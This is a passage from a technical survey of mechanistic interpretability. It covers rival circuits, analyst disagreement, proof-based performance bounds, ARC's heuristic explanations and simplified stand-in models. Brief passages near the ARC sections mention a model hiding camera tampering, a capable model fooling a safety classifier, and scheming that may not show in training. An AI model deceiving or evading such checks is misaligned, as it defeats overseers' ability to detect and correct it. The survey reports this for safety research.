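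Limiting the map makes the test informative again. Researchers often allow only linear maps, which read each variable from a direction in the activations. If a layer simply stores A and B, no straight line separates the inputs where they match from those where they differ. A linear map can't read XOR from that layer, although a lookup table can. The linear map's failure is the correct result, because the network hasn't computed XOR yet. Researchers can also test the map on inputs they didn't use to fit it, since a memorized table has no entries for new inputs. Fitting the same kind of map to a network with random weights, or to a deliberately wrong algorithm, shows how high a score the map alone can produce.

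Each limit has a drawback. For example, a network may store a variable in a nonlinear form, so a linear map could miss a real step. The limits also don't guarantee a single answer. Méloux and colleagues used simple maps that convert ranges of activation in groups of neurons to the values 0 and 1, and still found 159 perfect placements.

### Rival circuits in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for rival circuits in GPT-2. Their method learns which connections to keep and penalizes reusing connections from circuits it has already found. For indirect object identification, it found circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections. Each circuit chose the right name on every test prompt when all other connections were set to zero. The two circuits shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections in either. Two random circuits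 of these sizes would share about 46.

Chen and colleagues conclude that both mechanisms operate side by side in the normal model, but one of their results makes this doubtful. When they deleted the first circuit, the model lost only 96 of the second circuit's connections, yet its accuracy fell to 46%, no better than guessing. The second circuit is therefore not an independent backup. Either it needs the 96 connections it shares with the first, or the rest of the model interferes with it once the first circuit is gone.

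The researchers ran the search 20 times and found only 11 connections that appeared in every circuit. Those 11 alone were enough to produce the right name more than 90% of the time, and three of them were enough for 86.7%. The three run from the input through the first MLP to head 10.7, a negative name mover, and on to the output. They carry no information about where the head should attend, so it presumably attends to every token equally and lowers the logit of the repeated name twice, which would be enough to favor the other name. In the intact model, however, the same head works against the right answer, so the model doesn't normally produce the answer this way.

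Rival circuits differ less when they have to meet a stricter requirement. Chen and colleagues also ran Edge Pruning, another search method, with two goals. The least similar pair of circuits shared 6.4% of their connections when circuits only had to choose the right name, and 34% when they had to match the model's full output distribution.

Chen and colleagues also give a theorem on when rival circuits exist. It assumes that each connection adds its own contribution to the logits, so a circuit's effect is roughly the sum of its connections' effects. If the model's top answer leads by γ, changing every logit by less than γ/2 can't change the answer. Two circuits with few connections in common will therefore both give the model's answers if their logits stay that close to the model's. The proof argues by counting that such pairs exist. If there are more circuits of a given size than distinguishable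 effects, at least two must have nearly the same effect.

We learn less about real models from the theorem than from the experiments. The counting argument proves only that two circuits resemble each other, and it assumes that both are close to the full model. It also works for only a few prompts. The proof treats a model of GPT-2 small's size as having 156 removable parts, which form at most about 6 × 10⁴⁵ circuits of any one size. If we track two logits per prompt and distinguish ten levels of each, 23 prompts allow 10⁴⁶ different effects, which is more than the number of circuits, so the argument no longer guarantees that two circuits will match.

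### When two analysts make different choices

Chen and colleagues deliberately searched for rival accounts. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked how often competent analysts would reach different conclusions just by making different reasonable choices. This question matters in practice because the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the systems' general logic. A circuit is poor evidence for such a document if a second analyst using the same tool would have documented an incompatible account.

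Mahale preregistered the analysis and took every option from published software. The plan combined seven search objectives, seven ablation methods, four kinds of altered prompt, four evaluation metrics, three size thresholds, two prompt variants and five samples of prompts, leaving out combinations that would have duplicated others. One search objective crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations, or specifications, all for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small.

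For 8,279 specifications (52.3%), no circuit met the threshold. A fixed program turned each of the other 7,561 circuits into a statement about where the behavior mainly happens (early, middle or late layers) and whether it involves few, a moderate number of, or many components. If n_c specifications lead to statement c and N is the total, the chance that two specifications lead to different statements is

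F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

| Comparison | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| All specifications, full statement | 73.2% |
| Same evaluation metric, full statement | 59.4% |
| All specifications, layers only | 57.3% |
| Same circuit size, layers only | 27.1% |

The two most common statements conflict. In 41.1% of specifications, the behavior is attributed to many components in early layers, and in 28.5%, to a few components in late layers. Based on the totals for each group of layers, about 42% of all pairs of specifications have one result favoring early layers and the other favoring late layers. Different statements don't always contradict each other, since two analysts may both say "late layers" and differ only about the number of components.

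No single choice accounts for the disagreement. Fixing the evaluation metric reduced it more than fixing any other option, but 59.4% of pairs still had different statements. Comparing only circuits with the same number of connections, a number analysts don't choose directly, lowered the share to 27.1%, which is still above the 20% limit Mahale had set in advance. That average also hides large differences by circuit size. All the circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections led to the same statement, while for smaller circuits, between 34% and 58% of same-size pairs had different full statements.

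Mahale also compared the discovered circuits with random ones. Among circuits of equal size, discovered circuits led to different statements for 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for random circuits. Without matching for size, the discovered circuits were less consistent (73.2% compared with 67.7%), because random circuits with 1,000 connections or more touch every component and so always lead to the same statement. The search methods do find something real about the model, but not enough to determine where the behavior happens.

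The surviving circuits aren't a balanced sample. One metric lost 0.3% of its specifications and another lost 77.9%, so about half of the circuits came from a single metric. Many circuits were also poor, because a third had only ten connections and the smallest were about 51% accurate. Careful analysts would probably reject circuits that do hardly better than guessing, so the 73.2% may overstate how often they would disagree. But the software lacked some defensible methods, such as optimal ablation, and including them could have added more disagreement.

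Mahale proposes a rule for deciding when evidence of this kind is fit to file. An analyst lists the defensible specifications and finds the share π* that leads to the most common statement. The statement is "filable" at tolerance α if

π* ≥ 1 − α

Here π* is 41.1%, far below the 80% that even the loosest tolerance in the plan requires. The rule is practical because regulators don't have to decide which method is right, but it measures consistency rather than truth. A false statement would pass if all the methods had the same bias, and a vague one would pass because it leaves little to disagree about. The study also covers only one model and one task. Mahale has planned a replication on another model, Pythia-160m, but has not yet run it.

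### Different circuits that do the same work

Disagreement between circuits would matter less if they were partial views of the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues found evidence for this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to predict the next word in a repeated sequence of unrelated words, such as D after A B C D … A B C. The researchers sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training data, added a mixed control, and ran ACDC three times on each. In the largest model, circuits from different bands shared an average of only 37% of their connections.

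The researchers then tested each circuit on words from the other bands. Connections that ACDC had selected for only one band improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on the band they were selected for. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy. They also swapped activations between prompts from different bands in the intact model. In the same four models, the answer followed the swapped activations at least 94% of the time, so these models seem to represent the answer in the same way for rare and common words.

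Researchers trained small transformers to follow either of two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorized answer, to check that their tests could detect a real difference. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that the rules relied on different components. In those six, connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

These results seem to conflict with Mahale's, but the two studies define sameness differently.

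| | Mahale | Bayat Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | The analyst's method | How common the words in the prompts were |
| Circuits compared | All that met the threshold, including some near 50% accuracy | Mostly circuits that kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy |
| Main test of sameness | Do they lead to the same statement? | Do they work on each other's prompts? |

Mahale argues that the GPT-2 circuits aren't interchangeable, because they succeed on different prompts. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of prompts, barely more than chance would produce given their accuracies (κ = 0.015). Bayat Makou and colleagues report 78% to 93% agreement for their four larger models, but they don't correct this range for chance. Their circuits averaged 88% to 96% accuracy in those models, so unrelated errors would produce about 79% to 92% agreement. The studies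 hardly conflict on this measure, since neither gives clear evidence that different circuits fail on the same prompts. The better evidence for a shared mechanism comes from testing circuits on other bands and from swapping activations.

Two circuits that fail on different prompts don't necessarily reflect different mechanisms either, because a circuit's errors depend partly on what the search happened to cut. The model may well have one way of doing a task even when analysts extract conflicting accounts of it. That doesn't help someone who has to rely on one of those accounts. If one places the behavior mainly in early layers and another places it mainly in late ones, they can't both be right.

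Whether two circuits look alike also depends on the level of comparison. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared circuits from two versions of a transformer trained to predict steps in formal proofs. One version had most of its weights fixed at zero. The circuits shared few groups of connections but many attention heads. Much of the overlap in heads disappeared when the researchers broke ties between equally scored heads at random.

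### More alternatives when the model is unsure

The number of rival accounts can vary between prompts in the same model. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question, which in this example is who the main character is. In 28 of 32 cases across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, the model then ranked the intermediate name above the right answer.

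Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, at least two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer on their own. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer had originally led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where it had led by more.

Arithmetic may explain much of this difference. If each of 12 neurons reduces the lead by 1, reversing a lead of 3.5 takes four neurons, and the 12 can be divided into three separate sets of four. Reversing a lead of 6.5 takes seven, so any two sets of seven must overlap. The finding therefore shows that more interventions can change a model's answer when it is unsure, but not that the model has more mechanisms in those cases. The confident cases could also have alternatives outside the 12 neurons. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing results from one of the models, and calls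 the finding exploratory.

Still, the finding is another reason to be cautious about dropping ambiguous prompts. If a researcher drops prompts where the top two logits are close, rival groups of neurons are likely to be hardest to find on the prompts that remain. The account may then seem more accurate than it would on the full set, and rival accounts may seem rarer. A researcher who claims that only one group of neurons is responsible should also look for alternatives on the dropped prompts.

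### Whether an account has to be unique

Some researchers see no problem in having several accounts. Méloux and colleagues describe the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it predicts the model's behavior and lets people control it. Wu and colleagues defended their method partly on these grounds in the dispute over patching along a single direction. Physics has a precedent in the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. The case for accepting rival circuits is weaker, because physicists can derive one formulation from the other, whereas researchers have only observed that the circuits agree on the prompts they tried.

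Others want to know which process the model actually runs, and they can't learn this from a test that incompatible accounts can pass. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests for this purpose, which would require an account to cover all of the model's internal states and give a causal reason for leaving any component out. They also recommend combining several kinds of evidence, but accept that a unique explanation may be unattainable.

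A more modest aim is to find out which models share an account, without identifying the account. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) create variants of two models by altering components outside their circuits. They then check whether the activations of one model's variants are as similar to the other model's activations as to those of their own model. On indirect object identification, the average score was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. The method depends on knowing which components lie outside the circuit, so if the circuit is uncertain, the comparison is too.

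When several accounts pass the tests, their number matters less for safety work than whether they agree on the point at issue. The evidence supports a conclusion only if every one of these accounts implies it. If they all predict that a model will refuse a request, we don't need to know which is right.

| Use | Can it tolerate several accounts? |
|---|---|
| Choosing what to test next | Yes, and prompts on which the accounts disagree are especially useful |
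| Predicting outputs | Yes, on inputs where the accounts agree |
| Steering the model | Yes, if researchers measure the effect directly |
| Removing a dangerous ability | Only if the removal blocks every route to it |
| Showing that the model ignores some information | Only if no surviving account uses that information |

The last two uses are the most demanding. When Chen and colleagues removed any one of the three connections described above from the full GPT-2 model, it still chose the right name at least 99.8% of the time. If the task had been a dangerous ability, a developer could not have removed it by disabling just one of those connections. Similarly, a lender can't claim that its model ignores an applicant's gender if the model uses gender under even one surviving account. Nobody can list every account of a large model, so such a claim also needs a limit on how much anything outside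 the known accounts could change the answer.

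## How proofs bound what an account leaves out

A mathematical proof can limit how much the parts of a model that an account leaves out could matter. Researchers work out the most damage those parts could do to the model's performance on any input in a stated set, rather than ablating them and measuring the effect. Allowing for that much damage gives a guaranteed minimum for the model's performance.

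Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed grading accounts this way. A researcher uses the account to write a program that reads a model's weights and computes a number b, then proves that

b ≤ the model's true accuracy

The theorem holds for any weights the architecture can have, so a wrong account can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false. Researchers can therefore judge an account by how close b comes to the true accuracy and how much computation the program needs. Running the model on every input gives the exact accuracy but uses no understanding of the model. Proving that accuracy is at least 0% takes no computation at all. A good account lets researchers prove a high bound with little computation.

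### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and no MLPs, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible sequences. In the researchers' account, the head attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, and the order of the numbers hardly matters.

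One proof uses only part of this account. The head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each number, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't cause more error than the worst of them would alone. To certify the sequence 5, 20, 50, 12, the proof only has to check simpler sequences with the same largest and final numbers, such as 5, 5, 50, 12 and 20, 20, 50, 12. These contain at most three different numbers, so the computation grows with the cube of the range of numbers. The "sub-cubic" proofs use the whole account. For example, they group all numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for what the head copies from any of them.

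| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) |
| Cubic | 95.31% | 2²⁵ (34 million) |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ (2 million) |
| Sub-cubic, without the "mean+diff" trick | 34.9% | 2²¹ (2 million) |

The cubic proof needs about four million times less computation than running every sequence, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than 5 points lower. The sub-cubic proof reduces computation by another factor of 16 but lowers the guaranteed accuracy by another 25 points.

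The last two rows show how much a bound can depend on the proof writer's choices. Suppose two parts of a model contribute 0 and 10 in one case, and 10 and 0 in another. Their sum is always 10, but adding the minimum of each part gives a lower bound of 0, because it combines cases that never occur together. The mean+diff trick avoids much of this loss by moving the average contribution of one part into the calculation for the other. It doubled the bound for the same models with about the same amount of computation. A low bound may therefore mean that the account is poor or that nobody has yet found a good way to use it in a proof.

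Some evidence suggests that the account matters too. Several of the sub-cubic proofs treat the head's attention scores as if they depended only on the size of each number. Gross and colleagues found that the more closely a model fit this assumption, the higher the bound tended to be, even among proofs of the same type. For the type with the clearest trend, closeness of fit accounted for about 41% of the variation in the bound between models. They also could not find a way to check the copying step with little computation, and they suspect this is partly because they don't understand how the weights carry it out.

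### How unexplained noise weakens a bound

An account always leaves some small numbers unexplained, and in a proof we have to assume that they combine in the most harmful way. Suppose 100 parts of a model each add an unexplained error of 0.1, upwards or downwards with equal chance. If the errors are unrelated, their total is typically about 1, but in the worst case it is 10. If the right answer leads by 5, the model will almost never make a mistake, but we can't prove this without showing that the errors mostly cancel.

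Errors can grow even faster when parts of a model multiply one another's outputs. The attention scores in the four-number models come from a product of four matrices. The main pattern in that product is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so ignoring everything else introduces little error. But when Gross and colleagues simplified the four matrices separately and assumed the worst about how the errors would combine, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, and the resulting guarantee for the model's accuracy was trivial. They could avoid this by multiplying out the matrices, but that takes more computation. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in a network, which would make this a general obstacle to short proofs.

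### The dispute over group multiplication

Researchers have also used proofs to compare rival accounts of the same networks. The networks' task was group multiplication, and the main example was the group of all 120 ways to reorder five objects. The network receives two reorderings and has to output the single reordering that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that the networks do this with matrices. Mathematicians can assign a matrix ρ(a) to each reordering a so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the reorderings. On this account, the network multiplies the matrices for its two inputs, a and b, and scores each possible answer c by

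trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹)

where c⁻¹ undoes c, and the trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when c is the correct answer.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a different algorithm in similar networks. The paper's account divides the reorderings into blocks called cosets. For example, one coset contains every reordering that moves the first object to third place. If the first input moves an object from first place to third, and the second moves whatever is in third place to fifth, the answer must move that object from first place to fifth. Enough facts of this kind leave only one possible answer.

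*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2025) proposed an explanation that combines earlier accounts of these networks. It found that the weights do come from matrices of the kind Chughtai and colleagues described, but that the networks also rely on small sets of vectors, and each matrix only reorders the vectors within a set. The reorderings that leave a given vector in place form a subgroup, which explains why Stander and colleagues saw cosets.

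They then turned the accounts into proofs. With their own account, they guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on reorderings of five objects, and this was about three times faster than checking every pair of inputs. They could not obtain a useful bound from either of the earlier accounts alone.

This result is good evidence that the new account describes many of these networks more completely. It doesn't show that the earlier accounts were false, because a true but incomplete description can also fail to give a useful bound. The researchers who tried to write proofs from the older accounts also proposed the new one, and someone else might get better bounds from the older accounts. In the other 55% of networks, the problem may lie in either the account or the proof. The proofs also concern only accuracy, so they can't rule out another account that would give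 an equally good bound. Since there are only 14,400 pairs of inputs, the networks' accuracy could be measured directly, and the proofs were useful for comparing the explanations.

### Circuits with guarantees

Two papers from 2026 attach guarantees to circuits that a program finds automatically, but they guarantee different things. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, take a circuit and prove that it stays close to the full model. Their first guarantee covers every input within a small distance of certain chosen inputs. For each such input z,

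‖circuit(z) − model(z)‖ ≤ δ

where δ is the largest difference the researcher will accept, and everything outside the circuit stays at fixed values. The second guarantee covers interventions. It keeps the chosen inputs as they are but lets the activations outside the circuit take any values that the model could produce on some input in a stated region. Neither guarantee covers inputs far from the chosen ones or activations that no input in the region would produce.

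To check the first guarantee, Hadad and colleagues joined the model and the circuit into one network with a shared input, then used existing software for verifying neural networks to bound the difference between their outputs. They compared circuits found this way with circuits that had only passed tests on sampled inputs. The table shows how many circuits in the second group also met the guarantee, and how long each method took on average.

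| Images | Sampled circuits that met the guarantee | Time with sampling | Time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (views from a taxiing aircraft) | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

Most of the sampled circuits matched the model on the inputs tested but not on all the nearly identical ones. The circuits found with proofs were guaranteed to match it on those too, and were only slightly larger.

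### Why removing one part at a time can fail

Many search methods, including one of those used by Hadad and colleagues, are greedy. They remove one component at a time and keep each removal that does no harm. The following example shows how they can miss a smaller circuit. A network receives a number x between 0 and 1 and has three hidden units:

v₁ = ReLU(x), v₂ = ReLU(x), v₃ = x

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, so all three units equal x here, and the output, v₁ − v₂ + v₃, is also x. Setting either v₁ or v₃ to zero changes the output to 0, and setting only v₂ to zero changes it to 2x, so a greedy search stops at once and returns all three units. But v₁ and v₂ cancel, so we can remove both and still get x, which leaves v₃ alone as a circuit of minimum size.

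Hadad and colleagues prove that a greedy search can't make this mistake if the test is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a passing circuit never makes it fail. They show that a test is monotonic if it combines both of their guarantees, covers interventions from at least as wide a region as the inputs, and allows activations from different inputs to occur together.

In the three-unit network, this stricter test rules out v₃ as a circuit, because an intervention could now set v₁ to 1 and v₂ to 0, which would add 1 to the output. So v₃ is a circuit only if we exclude interventions that break the link between v₁ and v₂. Even under a monotonic test, a greedy search ensures only that no group of components can be removed from the circuit it finds. A different circuit may still be smaller.

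### Circuits that survive changes to the dataset

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address a different weakness, that a few changes to the examples can lead a search method to a different circuit. Their procedure deletes each example with a fixed probability p, runs the search on what is left, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component enters the circuit if the evidence shows that the search would select it in more than a share τ of such runs. The procedure leaves out components on which the runs disagree. The decision about each remaining component is then stable under up to

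r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down,

insertions, deletions or substitutions of examples, with 99.9% confidence. More precisely, their proof shows that most runs would still make the same decision after the changes, though the majority might no longer exceed τ.

The image classifier tests used 50 images per class with p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, so the guarantee covers a single change (r = 1). For GPT-2 small, r ranged from 8 to 59 with 100 prompts per task. The higher values require p = 0.99, which leaves an average of one prompt per run, so a component passes only if the search selects it from almost any single prompt. On indirect object identification, the certified circuit needed 58% fewer connections than an ordinary one to choose the right name every time.

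A circuit can be stable without being faithful to the model. Anani and colleagues tested circuits from an image classifier on photographs chosen because such classifiers get them wrong. The full model was right on 7% of them, while the certified circuits were right on 94%. A circuit that succeeds where the model nearly always fails is a poor description of the model, though Anani and colleagues present the result as a sign that the circuits capture the concept better than the model does. They also tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would have scored 100% on crocodiles.

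### Explanations that later arguments can overturn

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the work by Gross and colleagues, considers proof too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that it is usually hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, mathematicians expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, because they know of no reason for any digit to be more common than another, but nobody has proved it. A heuristic explanation similarly assumes by default that the unexplained parts of a network are unrelated to one another. It gives a best estimate, which researchers revise if someone points out a pattern they missed. ARC applied this approach to the four-number model, and the estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds did.

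To grade heuristic explanations, ARC counts surprise in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

In its example, a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates has eight inputs and outputs TRUE on all 256 combinations. With no explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which is 1 bit, so the total is 256 bits. If we notice that the last gate is an OR, we expect TRUE three quarters of the time. Stating this takes 1 bit and lowers the total to about 107 bits, so it is useful even though it proves nothing. The full explanation is that one half of the circuit computes the opposite of the other, so one of the two is always TRUE. Describing this takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise, so the total is 23 bits.

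ARC hopes that such explanations could also distinguish between different reasons for the same output. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives the example of a model that predicts a smiling face on camera. The model may predict this because it expects a person to be there, or because it expects someone to tamper with the camera. If researchers had an explanation of the usual case, they could check whether it also accounts for a new prediction. A 2026 overview by one of ARC's researchers acknowledges that nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and describes it as "mostly on the back burner".

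### ARC's results in 2025 and 2026

ARC has meanwhile concentrated on the narrower goal of estimating a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates why this would matter for safety with a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need around 10¹⁸ inputs to estimate the combined probability. Someone who knew the conditions were independent could estimate each one separately, using about three million inputs in total, and multiply the results.

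By the end of 2025, ARC had matched sampling on some problems with random components, such as estimating what fraction of directions in space satisfy a set of random constraints. In 2026 it published a result for networks made only of MLP layers, with random weights. The method tracks the statistics of the activations from one layer to the next, without ever running the network. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, for networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. It did even better on rare outputs. With about as much computation as N samples require, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%.

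The method doesn't yet work on trained networks, where patterns it ignores can become important during training. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) also lists very deep and very narrow random networks as open problems, and suggests that explaining trained networks will probably require a record of their training. Critics also doubt that a search for explanations would find the right things. A discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* points out that a model's scheming, meaning its secret pursuit of its own goals, may have no effect on its performance in training, so an explanation of that performance could leave the scheming out.

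In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, gives the organization about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI far surpasses human abilities. Christiano thinks good explanations of neural networks very likely exist, but sees less than an even chance that researchers can find them efficiently. Such explanations might also be as large as the network and impossible for a person to read, so the project, if it succeeds, could replace simplified accounts with explanations that only a computer can use.

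### Where the guarantees stop

The strongest guarantees are for the smallest models. Gross and colleagues proved bounds for a transformer with a single attention head, and Hadad and colleagues needed around 50 minutes to find one circuit in a small image classifier. Anani and colleagues could work with GPT-2 small because their method only reruns a search and doesn't bound what the model computes. It guarantees stability, which takes less computation than guaranteeing faithfulness but supports a weaker claim.

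Proofs also need a formal specification. The largest of four numbers is easy to define, but nobody has a formula for whether an answer is harmful or honest. A developer could use a second model to classify outputs as safe or unsafe, then prove that the first model rarely produces outputs classified as unsafe. That proof would be only as reliable as the classifier, and ARC expects a sufficiently capable model to find ways to fool such a classifier.

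Even with a perfect specification, a bound on average accuracy may be too loose to rule out rare failures. The cubic proof guarantees 95.31% accuracy, which leaves about 787,000 of the 16.8 million sequences uncertified, though the models fail on about 13,000. If the failures that matter occur on one input in a million, we can't use a bound with 5 percentage points of slack to distinguish a model that has them from one that doesn't.

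Finally, a proof covers only the inputs in its statement. Even a perfect proof about the indirect object templates would not apply to a prompt that repeats both names. For a deployed model, the relevant inputs are whatever users will type, which no one can list in advance. ARC plans to learn about these inputs from samples, reasoning that training may have shaped a model to look safe but nothing has shaped the world's inputs to look safe. That reasoning fails if some users deliberately look for inputs that make the model misbehave.

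## Whether the account predicts new behavior

When no proof covers the inputs that matter, researchers can still use an account to predict what the model will do on some of them, then run the model and check. A correct prediction is usually stronger evidence than an equally good fit to known results, because a researcher who has seen the results can adjust the account to match them.

A model's answers to ten yes-or-no prompts can form 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different patterns. A researcher who can choose among enough rules will find one that matches whichever pattern occurred, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the rule describes the model. If the researcher instead fixes the rule before seeing the answers, a rule unrelated to how the model works has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten. In Mayo's terms, only the second test is severe. Whether the results could have influenced the account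 matters more than which came first, so answers recorded a year ago are still a fair test if the researcher never looked at them.

Researchers can test predictions on three kinds of new input.

| New inputs | Example for the indirect object circuit | What a correct prediction counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh inputs of the same kind | New sentences from the 15 templates | The account fits only the sentences used to build it |
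| Inputs of a different kind | Sentences in which both names occur twice | The account holds only for the templates |
| Inputs edited to separate rival causes | "When Mary and John went to the store, the clerk recognized John and gave a drink to" | The rival account |

In the last example, John's name is repeated but the clerk does the giving, so the example separates the repeated name from the giver. Causal scrubbing could not do this with the original sentences. If the S-inhibition heads suppress the repeated name, the model should still prefer "Mary" to "John". If they suppress the giver, they should not make the model favor either name. A few dozen such sentences could distinguish two accounts that score the same on 100,000 ordinary ones.

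For inputs of a different kind, researchers can also make the more modest prediction of whether the model will answer correctly. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) identifies the mechanism a model uses on familiar inputs for each of five tasks, then checks whether the model still uses it on an unfamiliar one. The check requires running the model on the new input, so it is closer to monitoring than to forecasting, which Sharkey and colleagues consider harder but more desirable.

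A successful prediction may not confirm the mechanism proposed to explain it. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers on tasks where several rules give perfect answers on the training data but different answers elsewhere. From attention patterns on familiar data alone, they could predict which rule each model would follow on unfamiliar data. But ablation showed that some of these patterns suppressed the rule they predicted, so they predicted the behavior without causing it. Such predictions support a predictive claim about new inputs, but an algorithmic claim would still need evidence from interventions.

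### Simplifications that match only on familiar data

Researchers often simplify a model's activations before they interpret them, for example by plotting only the directions in which the activations vary most. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of the risk of doing this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They ran models with simplified activations in place of the real ones and compared the predictions with those of the original models.

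They simplified how an attention head matches queries to keys, in three ways:

- Singular value decomposition (SVD) keeps only the few directions that account for most of the variation in the queries and keys.
- Clustering replaces each query and key with the center of the nearest group of similar ones.
- One-hot attention gives all of a head's attention to the highest-scoring position.

The researchers fitted the first two to 1,000 training sequences. The third doesn't depend on any data.

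Their main models were two-layer transformers trained on balanced sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. To predict a closing bracket, the second layer finds the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. When the researchers used SVD to reduce that layer's queries and keys from 32 dimensions to four, the simplified model still matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. The familiar test sequences were all short, but the gap between the two models also appeared on new arrangements of similar length.

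The original model was right about 75% of the time on nesting deeper than in training. An eight-dimensional stand-in did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded, so someone relying on it would underestimate what the model can do. A stand-in with one-hot attention matched the original well on every other test but did slightly better on deeper nesting, so relying on it would lead someone to overestimate the model.

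The simplified queries and keys seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and lost finer distinctions between depths. Coarse information may be enough on easy sequences. Fitting the simplification to more varied data might help, but the choice of data can't fully explain the divergence, because one-hot attention wasn't fitted to data and still diverged.

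Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger models that predict the next character of computer code. They trained these models on Java functions and simplified one head at a time with SVD. The simplified versions matched the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which the models had not seen. The gap was largest for words that had appeared earlier in the function. When they reduced one head, which seems to be an induction head, from 64 dimensions to 16, agreement on such words was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in an unseen language. These figures cover only characters that the original model predicted correctly. Overall, agreement was lower on characters it predicted incorrectly.

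The gap did not appear for Java functions with deeper nesting, or when models trained to turn instructions into commands had to use a familiar verb in new combinations. The researchers tested small models and simplified one component at a time. They suspect simplifying a whole circuit might produce larger gaps.

### Replacement models in current research

The attribution graphs that Lindsey and colleagues used to study Claude 3.5 Haiku also describe a stand-in for the model, called a replacement model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build one. A transcoder, which is a network trained to predict the MLPs' output with only a few features active at a time, replaces the model's MLPs. The paper uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one.

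For an 18-layer language model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for a replacement of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The two figures aren't comparable because the first covers varied text but excludes tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with at least 80% confidence, while the second covers prompts written for the study's own tasks.

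The graphs come from a further version built separately for each prompt. Ameisen and colleagues fix the attention patterns at their values on that prompt and add corrections for the transcoder's errors. This local version reproduces the model's output exactly, but the match is not evidence for the graph because the corrections guarantee it.

They therefore tested whether changing an activation has similar effects in the local version and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction. The differences grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. This suggests that a graph may describe a short step well but be unreliable about a long chain of steps.

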